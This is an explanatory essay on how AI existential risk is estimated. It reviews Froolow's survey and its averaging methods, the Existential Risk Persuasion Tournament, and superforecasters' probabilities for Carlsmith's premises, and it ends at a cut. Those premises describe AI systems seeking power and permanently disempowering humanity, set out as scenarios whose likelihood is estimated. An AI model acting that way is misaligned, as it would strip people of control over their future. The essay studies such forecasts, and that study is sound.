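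Real research is rarely conclusive. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI takeover to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave it a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor hope research can also show whether the assumptions behind the AI scenarios are true. But they expect the two camps' differences in worldview to persist, and few people changed their minds during the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Studies of how criminals use AI, which they also recommend, seem more likely to be useful soon.

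### Acting on a flawed model

Individuals face the same problem when they plan their careers or savings. In 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a story about the rapid arrival of superhuman AI, along with a model of when AI might outperform the best human programmers. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the pseudonymous physicist titotal criticised the model's structure and its fit to past data, but objected most to "people taking shoddy toy models seriously and basing life decisions on them". Without offering a replacement model, titotal advised readers to make plans that can survive extreme uncertainty and to avoid actions that would backfire badly if they were wrong.

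Ben West asked in the comments which less shoddy model people should use instead. Gregory Lewis suggested considering many models, including some in which AI progress stalls, and giving very little weight to this one. Another commenter, JWS, said that a bad model can be worse than none. For instance, an influential economics paper on government debt helped politicians justify austerity before other researchers found a spreadsheet error in it. West replied that going by intuition is also a kind of model and deserves no special trust.

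West is right that doing nothing relies on assumptions. A 30-year-old who keeps paying into a pension is betting that the money will still be useful in 35 years. But some bets are more sensible than others. She can reduce her payments for two years and make up the difference later, whereas emptying the pension could ruin her if AI develops slowly. A weak model might be good enough to justify reducing her payments but not emptying the pension.

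Eli Lifland, who helped build the *AI 2027* model, mostly agreed that people shouldn't do things that would backfire if AI took longer to arrive. But he thought titotal's advice was hard to follow without at least a vague idea of how likely each outcome is. Some choices also have no safe middle option. Someone who wants to influence AI policy may have to choose between a government job now and years of training for a more senior one, and the better choice depends on how soon powerful AI arrives.

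Two other commenters on titotal's critique disagreed about whether to use a single probability. Anthony DiGiovanni prefers a range when any exact figure would be arbitrary. If one option is better at some probabilities in the range and worse at others, he thinks the expected consequences give no reason to prefer either. Ryan Greenblatt replied that an honest range would often run from nearly 0 to nearly 1 and leave people unable to decide anything, so they should act on their best estimate after allowing for errors in their models. DiGiovanni denied that ranges have to be so wide, or that his view favours inaction. In the earlier example, with a range of 1% to 10%, both would choose the safety tests over doing nothing. Greenblatt's approach would also give an answer about the pause, depending on whether the best estimate was above or below 4%.

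## Whether a surprising result comes from the evidence or the arithmetic

A model can surprise people because it contains information they lack, or because of how its maker processed information they already had. In the second case, there is little point in asking whether the model or the expert has more information. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), the same set of survey answers gives estimates from 1.6% to 23.2%, depending on how one combines them.

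A health economist wrote the essay under the pseudonym Froolow for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker, and entered it in a later contest as Alex Bates. The Future Fund estimated a 15% chance of catastrophe if someone invents AGI, and said that an estimate of 3%, for example, would make it change direction. Froolow's headline figure was 1.6%.

### One survey, two answers

Froolow surveyed 42 readers of three websites where people often discuss AI risk. Fourteen of them described themselves as at least marginally expert. He adapted his six questions from Carlsmith's premises, but he took the invention of AGI as given, set no deadline, and included a step to exclude catastrophes that people cause on purpose. Respondents answered each question assuming that the earlier steps had happened.

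| Step | Average of all 42 | Average of the 14 experts |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Safe systems are at first much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI receives inputs that let it do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It gains power until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 57.0% | 75.9% |
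| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six steps | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Direct estimate of the total | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The last two rows are fairly close, which Froolow took as a sign that people's answers were consistent.

Froolow then recombined the answers. For each of the six questions, a computer picked one person's answer at random, and it then multiplied the six answers together. It did this 5,000 times, out of roughly 5.5 billion possible combinations. Just over half of the products were below 3%, while about 5% of them were 50% or higher. Froolow summarised them all as 1.6%.

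His explanation is that high and low answers don't cancel out. If four steps are at 60% and one is at 10%, the product is 1.3%, and a sixth step at 100% can't raise it. That is true of any one combination, but it doesn't follow that the average combination is low. When the steps are independent, the average of the products equals the product of the averages, so recombining the answers can't by itself explain a fall from 18.7% to 1.6%.

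### What the method did for aliens

Froolow took the method from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018). The paradox is that a galaxy with so many stars ought to contain other civilisations, yet we see no sign of any. People usually estimate how many there should be by multiplying single best guesses for several factors, such as the share of suitable planets where life begins.

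Sandberg and colleagues use an invented example to show how multiplying best guesses can mislead. Nine factors multiply to give the chance that a star produces a civilisation, and each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2. With a best guess of 0.1 for each, the chance is one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilisations, and the probability that it contains none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But when a computer draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy contains no civilisations 21% of the time.

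"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" repeatedly picked a published estimate at random for each factor in the Drake equation and multiplied them together. In 30% of the results, the expected number of civilisations in the galaxy was below one. The figure rose to 52% when the paper used its own assessment of the scientific uncertainty. Seeing no sign of other civilisations should therefore not be very surprising.

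In the invented example, the average number of civilisations is still 100 after the random draws, because a few combinations give enormous numbers while many others give almost none. The chance of an empty galaxy rises because it depends on the spread of the numbers as well as their average. If N is the expected number of civilisations for a given combination, the chance of finding none is about e⁻ᴺ, and the overall chance is the average of e⁻ᴺ over the possible values of N.

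The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Froolow quotes, uses a coin flip to show that an average can be high even when there is a large chance of zero. If God creates ten billion civilisations on heads and none on tails, the average is five billion, but there is a 50% chance of none. A commenter on Froolow's essay changed the example so that the coin decides whether humanity's risk of extinction is 3% or 33%. The risk is then 18%, the plain average. An AI risk model already produces the probability we want, so there is no further step where the spread of possible values could change the answer.

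Used on AI risk in the way Sandberg and colleagues used it on aliens, the method gives the arithmetic mean of the 5,000 totals, which is 9.65%. Froolow reported a different kind of average. (The choice of average also matters for the MTAIR project's interactive model, which borrowed the same method.)

### Two kinds of average

Froolow used the geometric mean of odds, which averages log-odds, instead of the arithmetic mean, which averages the probabilities directly. *Average probabilities, not log odds* illustrates the choice with someone who has no idea which of two experts to trust, when one says 10% and the other says 1%. The arithmetic mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%.

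The two means diverge further as the estimates become more extreme, and the forecasting researcher Jaime Sevilla sees this as a reason to prefer the geometric mean of odds. Suppose the second expert is an insider with private information. It ought to matter whether she says 0.1% or 0.01%, but the arithmetic mean is about 5% in both cases. The geometric mean of odds falls from 1.04% to 0.33%.

Some evidence also supports the method. Sevilla cites a comparison with 1,300 forecasters and 69 questions about geopolitics, in which the method beat both the arithmetic mean and the median. On about 850 resolved Metaculus questions, it had a Brier score of 0.116, against 0.122 for the arithmetic mean. The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. Some of this advantage may come from the forecasters being too cautious, since any method that gives more extreme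 answers would then look good.

The main argument for using the arithmetic mean comes from betting. One of Froolow's commenters described a game that you win only if two coins both land heads. The first coin is fair. The second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and you have no idea which. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%. The arithmetic mean of those chances is 25%, while the geometric mean of odds gives about 9%.

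Suppose a bet pays you $80 if you win and costs you $20 if you lose. At 25%, the bet gains you $5 on average, and at 9% it appears to lose you $11. If you played many times, with a new random choice between the two kinds of coin each time, you would win a quarter of the games, so the arithmetic mean is the right number for this bet. The Future Fund had said it wanted probabilities in the form of fair betting odds.

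Toby Ord, who co-wrote the Fermi paper, has also argued against always using the geometric mean of odds. He imagines two surveyors estimating the chance that a holiday flat will collapse tonight. One says 50% and the other says one in ten trillion. The geometric mean of odds is about one in three million, which would make the flat seem safe enough, but nobody should sleep there when one of the surveyors thinks it is as likely as not to collapse.

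Sevilla agrees that the arithmetic mean is sometimes better. He recommends the geometric mean of odds for pooling forecasts from people who have each considered everything they know, and the arithmetic mean for combining models with mutually exclusive assumptions. The arithmetic mean applies in the game because the second coin can have only one of the two biases.

Even this rule doesn't cover every case. In another of Ord's examples, three players receive a jack, a queen and a king, one card each, and the highest card wins. The first two players look at their own cards, and each privately tells you that the third has a 50% chance of winning. A player holding the king would have said 0%, so the third player must have it and is certain to win. Yet any average of the two estimates is 50%. The right way to combine estimates depends on what the people who made them know, which you can't tell from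 the estimates alone.

Froolow describes his 5,000 totals as worlds we might be living in. Those worlds are mutually exclusive, so by Sevilla's rule he should use the arithmetic mean and report 9.65%. He could instead say that he is pooling forecasts, which would make the geometric mean of odds easier to defend. But then he should pool forecasts that people actually made, and almost certainly none of the 5,000 totals combines six answers from the same person.

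### Answers that belong together

Mixing the answers assumes that a person's view of one step is unrelated to their view of the others. A commenter showed how much this can matter with two imaginary respondents. One gives each of the six steps 10%, for a total of one in a million, while the other gives each step 99%, for a total of 94%. The table shows four ways of combining their answers, next to the corresponding results from the real survey.

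| | Two imaginary respondents | Froolow's survey |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's answers kept together, arithmetic mean | 47% | 17.3% |
| Answers mixed step by step, arithmetic mean | 2.6% | 9.65% |
| Each person's answers kept together, geometric mean of odds | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| Answers mixed step by step, geometric mean of odds | 0.1% | 1.6% |

As with Bostrom and Goertzel, averaging the totals assumes one person is right about everything, while mixing treats each step as a separate dispute. The commenter doubted that the steps were separate, because two people who disagree in the same direction at every step probably have some deeper disagreement. If the pessimist turned out to be wrong about the first step, we should also trust her less on the remaining five.

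Froolow thought 0.4% was a better summary of these two views than 47%, because the arithmetic mean is almost the same whether the optimist's estimate is one in a million or 1%. That is true, but if the pessimist has an even chance of being right, the risk is around 47% with either estimate from the optimist.

When two uncertain probabilities X and Y are correlated, the average of their product is

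average(XY) = average(X) × average(Y) + covariance(X, Y)

The covariance is positive when high values of X tend to go with high values of Y. Mixing the answers removes this covariance. In the real survey, mixing lowered the arithmetic mean from 17.3% to 9.65%, so people who gave high answers to some questions evidently tended to give high answers to others.

Whether to remove the correlation depends on its cause. Another commenter pointed out that it may reflect errors in people's reasoning, such as pessimism that affects every answer, in which case mixing the answers could improve the estimate. Or it may reflect a real connection between the steps. Froolow gives the example that copying a human brain might be the easiest way to build AGI, and might also make it easier to give AGI human values. In that case, mixing the answers discards something the respondents know.

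Sandberg and colleagues also treated their factors as uncorrelated. But they tested whether the factors might be linked by life spreading between planets or by bursts of radiation that sterilise whole regions, and found only a modest effect.

Froolow called correlation the strongest argument against applying the method to AI risk. He found more correlations between the survey answers than chance would produce, mostly involving the question about how hard safe systems are to build. He also calculated the result with each respondent's answers kept together, and concluded that mixing answers from different respondents might have roughly halved his figure. He thought an error of that size mattered little when people's estimates differed by factors of ten or more. That is a reasonable defence of the broad pattern, but it is less convincing for his headline figure, which he gave to two significant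 digits.

### Why the checks missed the problem

Froolow tested his result more thoroughly than most people who publish AI risk models do. He ran two sensitivity analyses, which use different data, and three validity checks, which test whether the model behaves as it should.

| Check | Result | What it established |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the 14 experts | 35–40% of totals below 3%, against just over half before | The pattern doesn't depend on the non-experts |
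| Use the estimates of Carlsmith and his reviewers, with the odds multiplied by 1.5 and AGI assumed | Again 35–40% of totals below 3% | The pattern doesn't depend on this survey |
| Use those estimates unadjusted | Low totals much more common than high ones | The adjustment didn't create the pattern |
| Vary Carlsmith's own numbers by at most 1% | Almost the same as simple multiplication | The method creates no spread when the inputs are nearly certain |
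| Merge some steps, leaving four | Fewer extremely low totals, but a similar geometric mean of odds | The pattern doesn't depend on having exactly six steps |

These results make it very likely that multiplying uncertain probabilities produces many low totals and a few high ones, as Froolow claimed. But every check mixed the answers in the same way, so none could test whether mixing was appropriate. They also could not show whether the geometric mean of odds was the right summary. The fourth check came closest to testing the method itself, but its inputs hardly varied, so all the averages were nearly the same and correlation could have almost no effect.

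A commenter suggested a more revealing check, which was to drop the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question. When Froolow tried this, the geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to about 7%. He called this an important limitation he had overlooked.

So the headline figure depended heavily on a few people. Only 10 of the 42 respondents gave any answer below 10%, and together they gave 19 such answers, out of about 250 in the survey. The computer picked six answers at a time, so more than a third of its combinations included at least one of the 19. The geometric mean of odds magnified the effect of these low answers. If one of 42 totals falls from 1% to one in a million, the arithmetic mean drops by about 0.02 percentage points, but the geometric mean of odds drops by about a fifth.

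Trimming doesn't necessarily improve the estimate, since the people who gave very low answers may have been right. But a forecaster who relies on the 1.6% needs a reason to trust those people in particular.

### Froolow's defence

Froolow's main claim was that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%, with a smaller chance that we live in one where it is very high. He thought funders should prepare separately for each possibility and spend more on finding out which is real. He didn't want readers to concentrate on the 1.6%. He had only a weak preference for the geometric mean of odds, and he agreed that an essay that only found a new way to average would be sophistry.

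He illustrated this with a house. Suppose an incompetent electrician called Smith wired some houses in a neighbourhood. Those houses each have a 50% chance of catching fire each year, and the others have a 1% chance. A buyer who doesn't know who wired her house might put the risk at 10%, but few houses in the area have a risk near 10%. She should find out whether Smith did the work, then either replace the wiring or stop worrying.

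This is a good argument for looking at the whole distribution when further research could narrow it. But until the buyer finds out about the wiring, 10% is still the right figure for deciding how much to pay for insurance.

The survey also probably didn't measure anything like the two kinds of house. A commenter imagined two people who both put the risk at 50%. One thinks the outcome depends on pure luck, like a coin flip in 2040. The other thinks that making AI safe is either very easy, with a 99% chance of survival, or very hard, with a 1% chance, and can't tell which. Research could be extremely valuable if the second person is right and useless if the first is, but both would give the same answer to the survey.

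Froolow did not ask respondents to describe their own uncertainty, because he planned to derive it from the differences between their answers. Some respondents told him that they couldn't answer accurately with a single number. His finding that just over half of the totals were below 3% therefore reflects how much the respondents disagreed. It supports a claim about possible worlds only if their disagreement matches the real uncertainty.

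### Changing one choice at a time

The simplest way to find the source of a conflict like this is to start from one of the two numbers and change one modelling choice at a time until you reach the other. Each row of the table differs from the one above in one respect.

| Procedure | Result |
|---|---|
| Take the geometric mean of odds for each step, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Take the arithmetic mean for each step, then multiply | 9.74% |
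| Mix the answers at random, multiply, and take the arithmetic mean of the totals | 9.65% |
| Do the same, but take the geometric mean of odds of the totals | 1.6% |

The first row is the product from Froolow's table of survey results, where he had already averaged the answers for each step using the geometric mean of odds. Most of those answers were above 50%, where this average tends to be higher than the arithmetic mean. For 60% and 99%, for example, the arithmetic mean is 79.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 92%. Most of the totals were well below 50%, where the geometric mean of odds tends to be lower. Using it therefore raised the figure at the start of the comparison and lowered the one at the end. Froolow acknowledged that changing his method partway through the table was "a tiny bit naughty", and said he had done it because other people calculated their totals that way.

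Random mixing, which looks like the main innovation, barely changes the estimate between the second and third rows. The remaining gap of 0.09 percentage points probably comes from missing answers and chance. The largest change is in the last row, where using a different average cuts the estimate by a factor of six without adding any information about AI.

The order of the changes can affect how important each one looks. Mixing different people's answers, instead of keeping each person's together, lowers the arithmetic mean by a factor of 1.8 but the geometric mean of odds by a factor of only 1.4. In the two-person example, it lowers the arithmetic mean by a factor of 18. It is therefore worth testing each choice from more than one starting point before deciding that it doesn't matter.

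Most of the conflict with the Future Fund disappears when we use the arithmetic mean. The survey's mean is 17.3% when each person's answers are kept together and 9.65% when answers from different people are mixed, and the Fund's 15% lies between the two. Both means are also within 7% to 35%, and the Fund would have counted a change as major only if its estimate had moved outside that range. The survey therefore gave the Fund little reason to change its mind, though 15% could still be wrong, because the respondents came from a small community and may share its mistakes.

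The same procedure also shows a conflict that isn't visible in Froolow's table. The respondents' direct estimates of the total had a geometric mean of odds of 23.2%. Multiplying each person's own six answers and averaging the products the same way gives 2.3%. The direct estimates looked consistent with the step-by-step answers in the table only because Froolow compared them with 18.7%, which he had calculated differently. A few people with tiny products could account for much of the tenfold gap, but at least some respondents must have given step-by-step answers that don't fit their overall estimate. Asking those people which answer they would change would be more useful than any further averaging.

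The survey also contains at least one disagreement plainly about AI. The self-described experts gave a 75.9% chance that a dangerous system would go on to disempower nearly everyone, compared with 57.0% for the whole group. If we change only that answer in the whole group's chain to the experts' figure, the product rises from 18.7% to 24.9%, a little over half the way to the experts' 29.6%. Froolow overstated this step's effect by attributing almost all of the difference to it, but no other step contributes as much. Evidence about whether people could contain a misbehaving AI might bring the two groups closer.

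## How reliable expert judgement of AI risk is

No method of averaging can show whether the people who answered Froolow's survey know anything about AI catastrophe. A forecaster who rejects a model because experts find its result implausible is also relying on people who may not know the subject. Because people's judgement can vary across parts of a subject, it helps to assess experts' predictions of what AI systems will be able to do separately from their predictions of whether those systems will cause a disaster.

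### When intuition deserves trust

For much of their careers, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman documented errors in intuitive judgement and Gary Klein studied people whose intuition works, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree when they began writing together, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agree that people develop skilled intuition under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to provide reliable cues, and people must have had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, which usually takes practice and good feedback.

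Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests showed it, although at first they couldn't say how. Researchers who asked them about specific cases found that the nurses were using real cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Stock traders fail the first condition, because any public information that could predict a share's price would already have changed the price. Political experts fail it too. Philip Tetlock studied their long-term forecasts for years and found them no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that large historical developments are too complex to forecast.

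Experts can't easily tell by introspection which kind of intuition they have. People feel confident when their information is consistent, even if it is flimsy. An expert's strong feeling that a model's answer is absurd is therefore weak evidence against the model, unless the expert has had a chance to learn what absurd answers look like.

Judgements of AI capabilities partly meet the two conditions. Developers release new systems every few months and researchers test many of them on the same tasks, so forecasters can find out within a year or two whether they expected too much or too little. Judgements of AI catastrophe meet neither. Nobody has seen such a catastrophe, so nobody has learned which signs come before one, and the outcome depends partly on the kind of political developments that Tetlock's experts forecast poorly.

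Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, and so gave them the disease. Warnings about AI could have the opposite effect, because if people act on a warning and prevent the disaster, the person who gave it will appear to have been wrong.

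Most professionals are skilled at only some of their tasks. Auditors who are good at checking unpaid invoices, for example, may be much worse at noticing fraud. Similarly, someone who is good at training AI systems may have no special insight into whether people could regain control of one. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many had little exposure to basic ideas in AI safety, and that those least familiar with these ideas were also the least worried. They may be less worried because they haven't read the arguments. But people who are already worried are more likely to read them, so the survey can't show that reading them would worry the others.

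### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Forecasters can go beyond intuition by spending weeks looking up evidence and arguing with each other. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies ways to improve predictions, encouraged this in its 2022 tournament by offering money for accuracy and for persuasive explanations. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 32 of whom specialised in AI. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in separate online groups of experts and superforecasters, and typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. Later, the experts and superforecasters debated each other.

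The table shows median forecasts for AI from a summary Rose Hadshar wrote with the Institute. An event counts as a catastrophe if more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. Extinction includes cases where the population falls below 5,000.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
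| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters', and for 2030 it is 200 times as high. Yet both groups gave the largest share to AI when the Institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks, so their disagreement about the probability affected that decision less than one might expect.

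The 3% is the median estimate of only 29 people, who were not a random sample of AI researchers. Across all fields, 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long been concerned with extinction risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion that worried people are more likely to take part.

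### Why the debate changed so few minds

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group moved the other much in four months of discussion. If each had thought the other equally well informed, both might have moved to about 1%, the average of 3% and 0.38% in log-odds. Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely on distant questions because they would never face the embarrassment of being proved wrong. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts would be.

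The second finding is better evidence of bias, because we would also expect the first from someone who sincerely believes that the danger will come from systems that don't exist yet.

Some participants gave more mundane explanations in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023). One recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten most of his own reasoning. Another said he had often changed his mind in conversation but couldn't remember doing so in a comment thread. The lack of movement in participants' views may therefore reflect the format as much as stubbornness.

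The Institute later brought together 22 people for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. By the end, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. They looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds, but they expected one of the best questions they found to close the gap by only about one percentage point. The tournament had the same difficulty, because the participants most and least worried about AI mostly agreed about the near future.

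The two groups in the collaboration were much closer in their forecasts for the next thousand years. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity in that time, and the worried group saw a 40% chance. These figures suggest that many sceptics reject the idea of a fast catastrophe but don't think AI is safe. They don't show that the groups disagree only about timing, because the question covered more than extinction, including large falls in population and very low well-being.

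### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check

Forecasting tournaments normally reward participants once the outcome is known, which does not work for a question about 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe existential risk as a subject with "slow accuracy feedback". For questions with dates after 2030, the tournament's organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would forecast, and received a higher score the closer those predictions were to the groups' actual forecasts.

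The idea is that if you have to predict what careful people will conclude, and you expect them to follow the evidence, you need to study the evidence too. The organisers can also pay the reward immediately. But the method rewards knowing what other people will say, which is not always the same as knowing the risk. If a participant has good reasons to believe that the risk is 20%, but knows that nearly everyone else will say 1%, she will score best by predicting that they will say 1%. She can still enter 20% as her own forecast, but she earns nothing for its accuracy.

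People with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. Among the best-scoring fifth of superforecasters, the median estimate for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. Among the best-scoring fifth of AI experts it was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. Hadshar mentions evidence that people with higher reciprocal scores tend to be more accurate on short-range questions, so these lower estimates may deserve extra weight.

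There are several reasons to give these results little weight. The best-scoring fifth of AI experts was only five people. The superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting the estimates of other superforecasters, many of whom had discussed forecasts together for years. They were no better than the experts at predicting the experts' estimates. People also tend to assume that others think as they do. Since most superforecasters gave low estimates, a participant who shared their view could predict their answers well without knowing anything more about AI.

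### The record on questions with known answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) compares the forecasts with what happened. Four of those questions were about AI progress, which both groups had underestimated. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result.

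| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four results two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The results aren't independent, because all four are largely explained by language models improving faster than people expected. It is therefore more sensible to raise our trust in the experts by a factor of two to four than by about 65, which would be the combined factor if the results were independent.

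Even that may be too generous, because the experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, so their forecasts were closer on AI but further off on climate technology. They may have been more optimistic about technology in general.

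Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat trend extrapolation.

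This resembles the success of statistical rules over experts in medicine and psychology, but the choice of questions helped the rules, because many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly. A no-change rule would have missed the gold-medal result. It would also give human extinction a probability of zero, and that forecast would look accurate until extinction happened.

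The Institute found no significant correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of any long-run risk, including extinction, so neither side can yet claim that the better forecasters agree with it. A connection might still appear later, because the 38 questions covered only about three years.

More of the tournament's questions will be answered in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he has said so, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is hardly any evidence. The Institute has also announced a panel that will question experts repeatedly about AI progress, which can show whether they change their minds when progress surprises them. The tournament can't show this because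 its forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

### Updating the old estimates for faster progress

The superforecasters' 0.38% rested partly on a view of AI progress that has since turned out to be too slow. A survey after the tournament helps estimate how much this matters. The 78 superforecasters who replied had given a median 0.225% chance of AI causing extinction by 2100. When the Institute asked them to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, their median rose to 1%. Among the AI experts who replied, the median rose from 2% to 6%.

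A superforecaster who held both median views, a total risk of 0.225% and a 1% risk if AGI arrives by 2070, could give AGI by 2070 at most a 22.5% chance, since anything higher would push her total above 0.225%. If the progress since 2022 persuaded her that AGI by 2070 was certain, her estimate of the risk would more than quadruple to 1%, compared with the experts' 6%. The gap between the groups would shrink only from a factor of nine to a factor of six.

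Faster progress therefore explains little of the disagreement. Most of it is about what would happen after AGI arrived, and none of the 38 resolved questions tested that.

### One project, four probabilities

The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report for Good Judgment in 2023 also gave probabilities for each of his six premises.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
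| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
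| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters thought it about twice as likely as Carlsmith did that the first three premises were all true, meaning that people would have the means and the motive to build such systems and would find safe ones much harder to make. But their probabilities for the last three premises multiply to 0.5%, against his 25%. They evidently expected people to notice the danger and stop it. They also doubted that a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe, which may partly be a disagreement about values. Even with Carlsmith's 95% in place of their 40% for that premise, the product of their probabilities for all six premises is only 0.5%.

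When Good Judgment asked for the probability that all six premises were true, the combined answer was 1%, about five times the product of the combined answers for the individual premises. These figures can be consistent, because combined answers don't have to multiply even when every individual's answers do. Suppose three people consider a chain of two steps.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
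| Ann | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Ben | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Cara | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 9% |
| Mean | 40% | 40% | 7.3% |

Each person has multiplied correctly, but the medians for the two steps multiply to 4%, well below the median total of 9%, and the means multiply to 16%, well above the mean total of 7.3%. Carlsmith published the individual superforecasters' probabilities, so readers can check whether any of them contradicted themselves by multiplying each person's own answers. Some of them probably contradicted themselves, as at least some of Froolow's respondents did.

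In another part of the project, superforecasters gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming that AGI arrived by 2070. This is higher than Carlsmith's original total, but the superforecasters' question had looser conditions. It assumed that AGI would arrive, allowed an extra 130 years for the catastrophe, and didn't require the catastrophe to follow Carlsmith's six steps.

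These differences could account for most of the gap, on a rough calculation. Dividing the 1% by the 80% for the first premise gives a risk of 1.25% if APS systems become possible. In the earlier tournament, superforecasters who assumed AGI by 2070 tripled their estimate of extinction risk, from 1% to 3%, when the deadline moved from 2100 to 2200. Tripling the 1.25% would give about 4%, and the looser description of the catastrophe could easily account for the rest of the gap.

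Superforecasters also gave AGI by 2070 a 40% chance, so this route contributes 40% × 6%, or 2.4%, to the total risk by 2200. A critic of a model could quote 0.2%, 1%, 2.4% or 6% as the view of superforecasters. Only the 1% is comparable with Carlsmith's 5%, because both are answers to the same question. Superforecasters do disagree with his model, but by a factor of 5 rather than the factor of 25 implied by the 0.2%.

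### How the format changes tiny probabilities

The way a question is asked can change people's estimates of the same event. In a survey connected with the tournament, the Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. When people answered in percentages, the median was 5%. When they first saw examples of very unlikely events and then answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", the median was around a million times lower, at less than one in ten million.

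The survey changed two things at once, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the odds and how much from the examples, though both could matter. People mostly see percentages between 1 and 99, such as in election forecasts, whereas they see long odds for lotteries and lightning. Someone who thinks that extinction is possible but very unlikely may choose whatever number sounds suitably low in the format the survey uses.

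An employee of the Institute, speaking for himself in the comments on its announcement, thought that the format would have affected tournament participants less, because the experts mostly had opinions already and superforecasters are used to thinking about probabilities. He is probably right, but the effect on the public was so large that even a much smaller one could matter. If the change of format moved experts' estimates by a tenth as many powers of ten as it moved the public's, it would cut their 3% to about 0.75%. Nobody has published the same experiment with experts, so the size of the effect on them is unknown.

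A number that people have just considered can also pull their estimate towards it, an effect called anchoring. In experiments that Kahneman and Klein describe, people who first consider whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000 give much higher estimates of the average price than people who first consider $30,000. Participants confidently deny that the number affected them.

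The tournament's background notes on AI risk listed seven earlier forecasts, including Carlsmith's, and four of the seven were exactly 5%. The superforecasters read the same notes and still gave forecasts well below 5%, so anchoring can't have determined everyone's answer. But the experts' 3% was not independent of the formal models it might seem to confirm or contradict.

### Why Carlsmith did not defer

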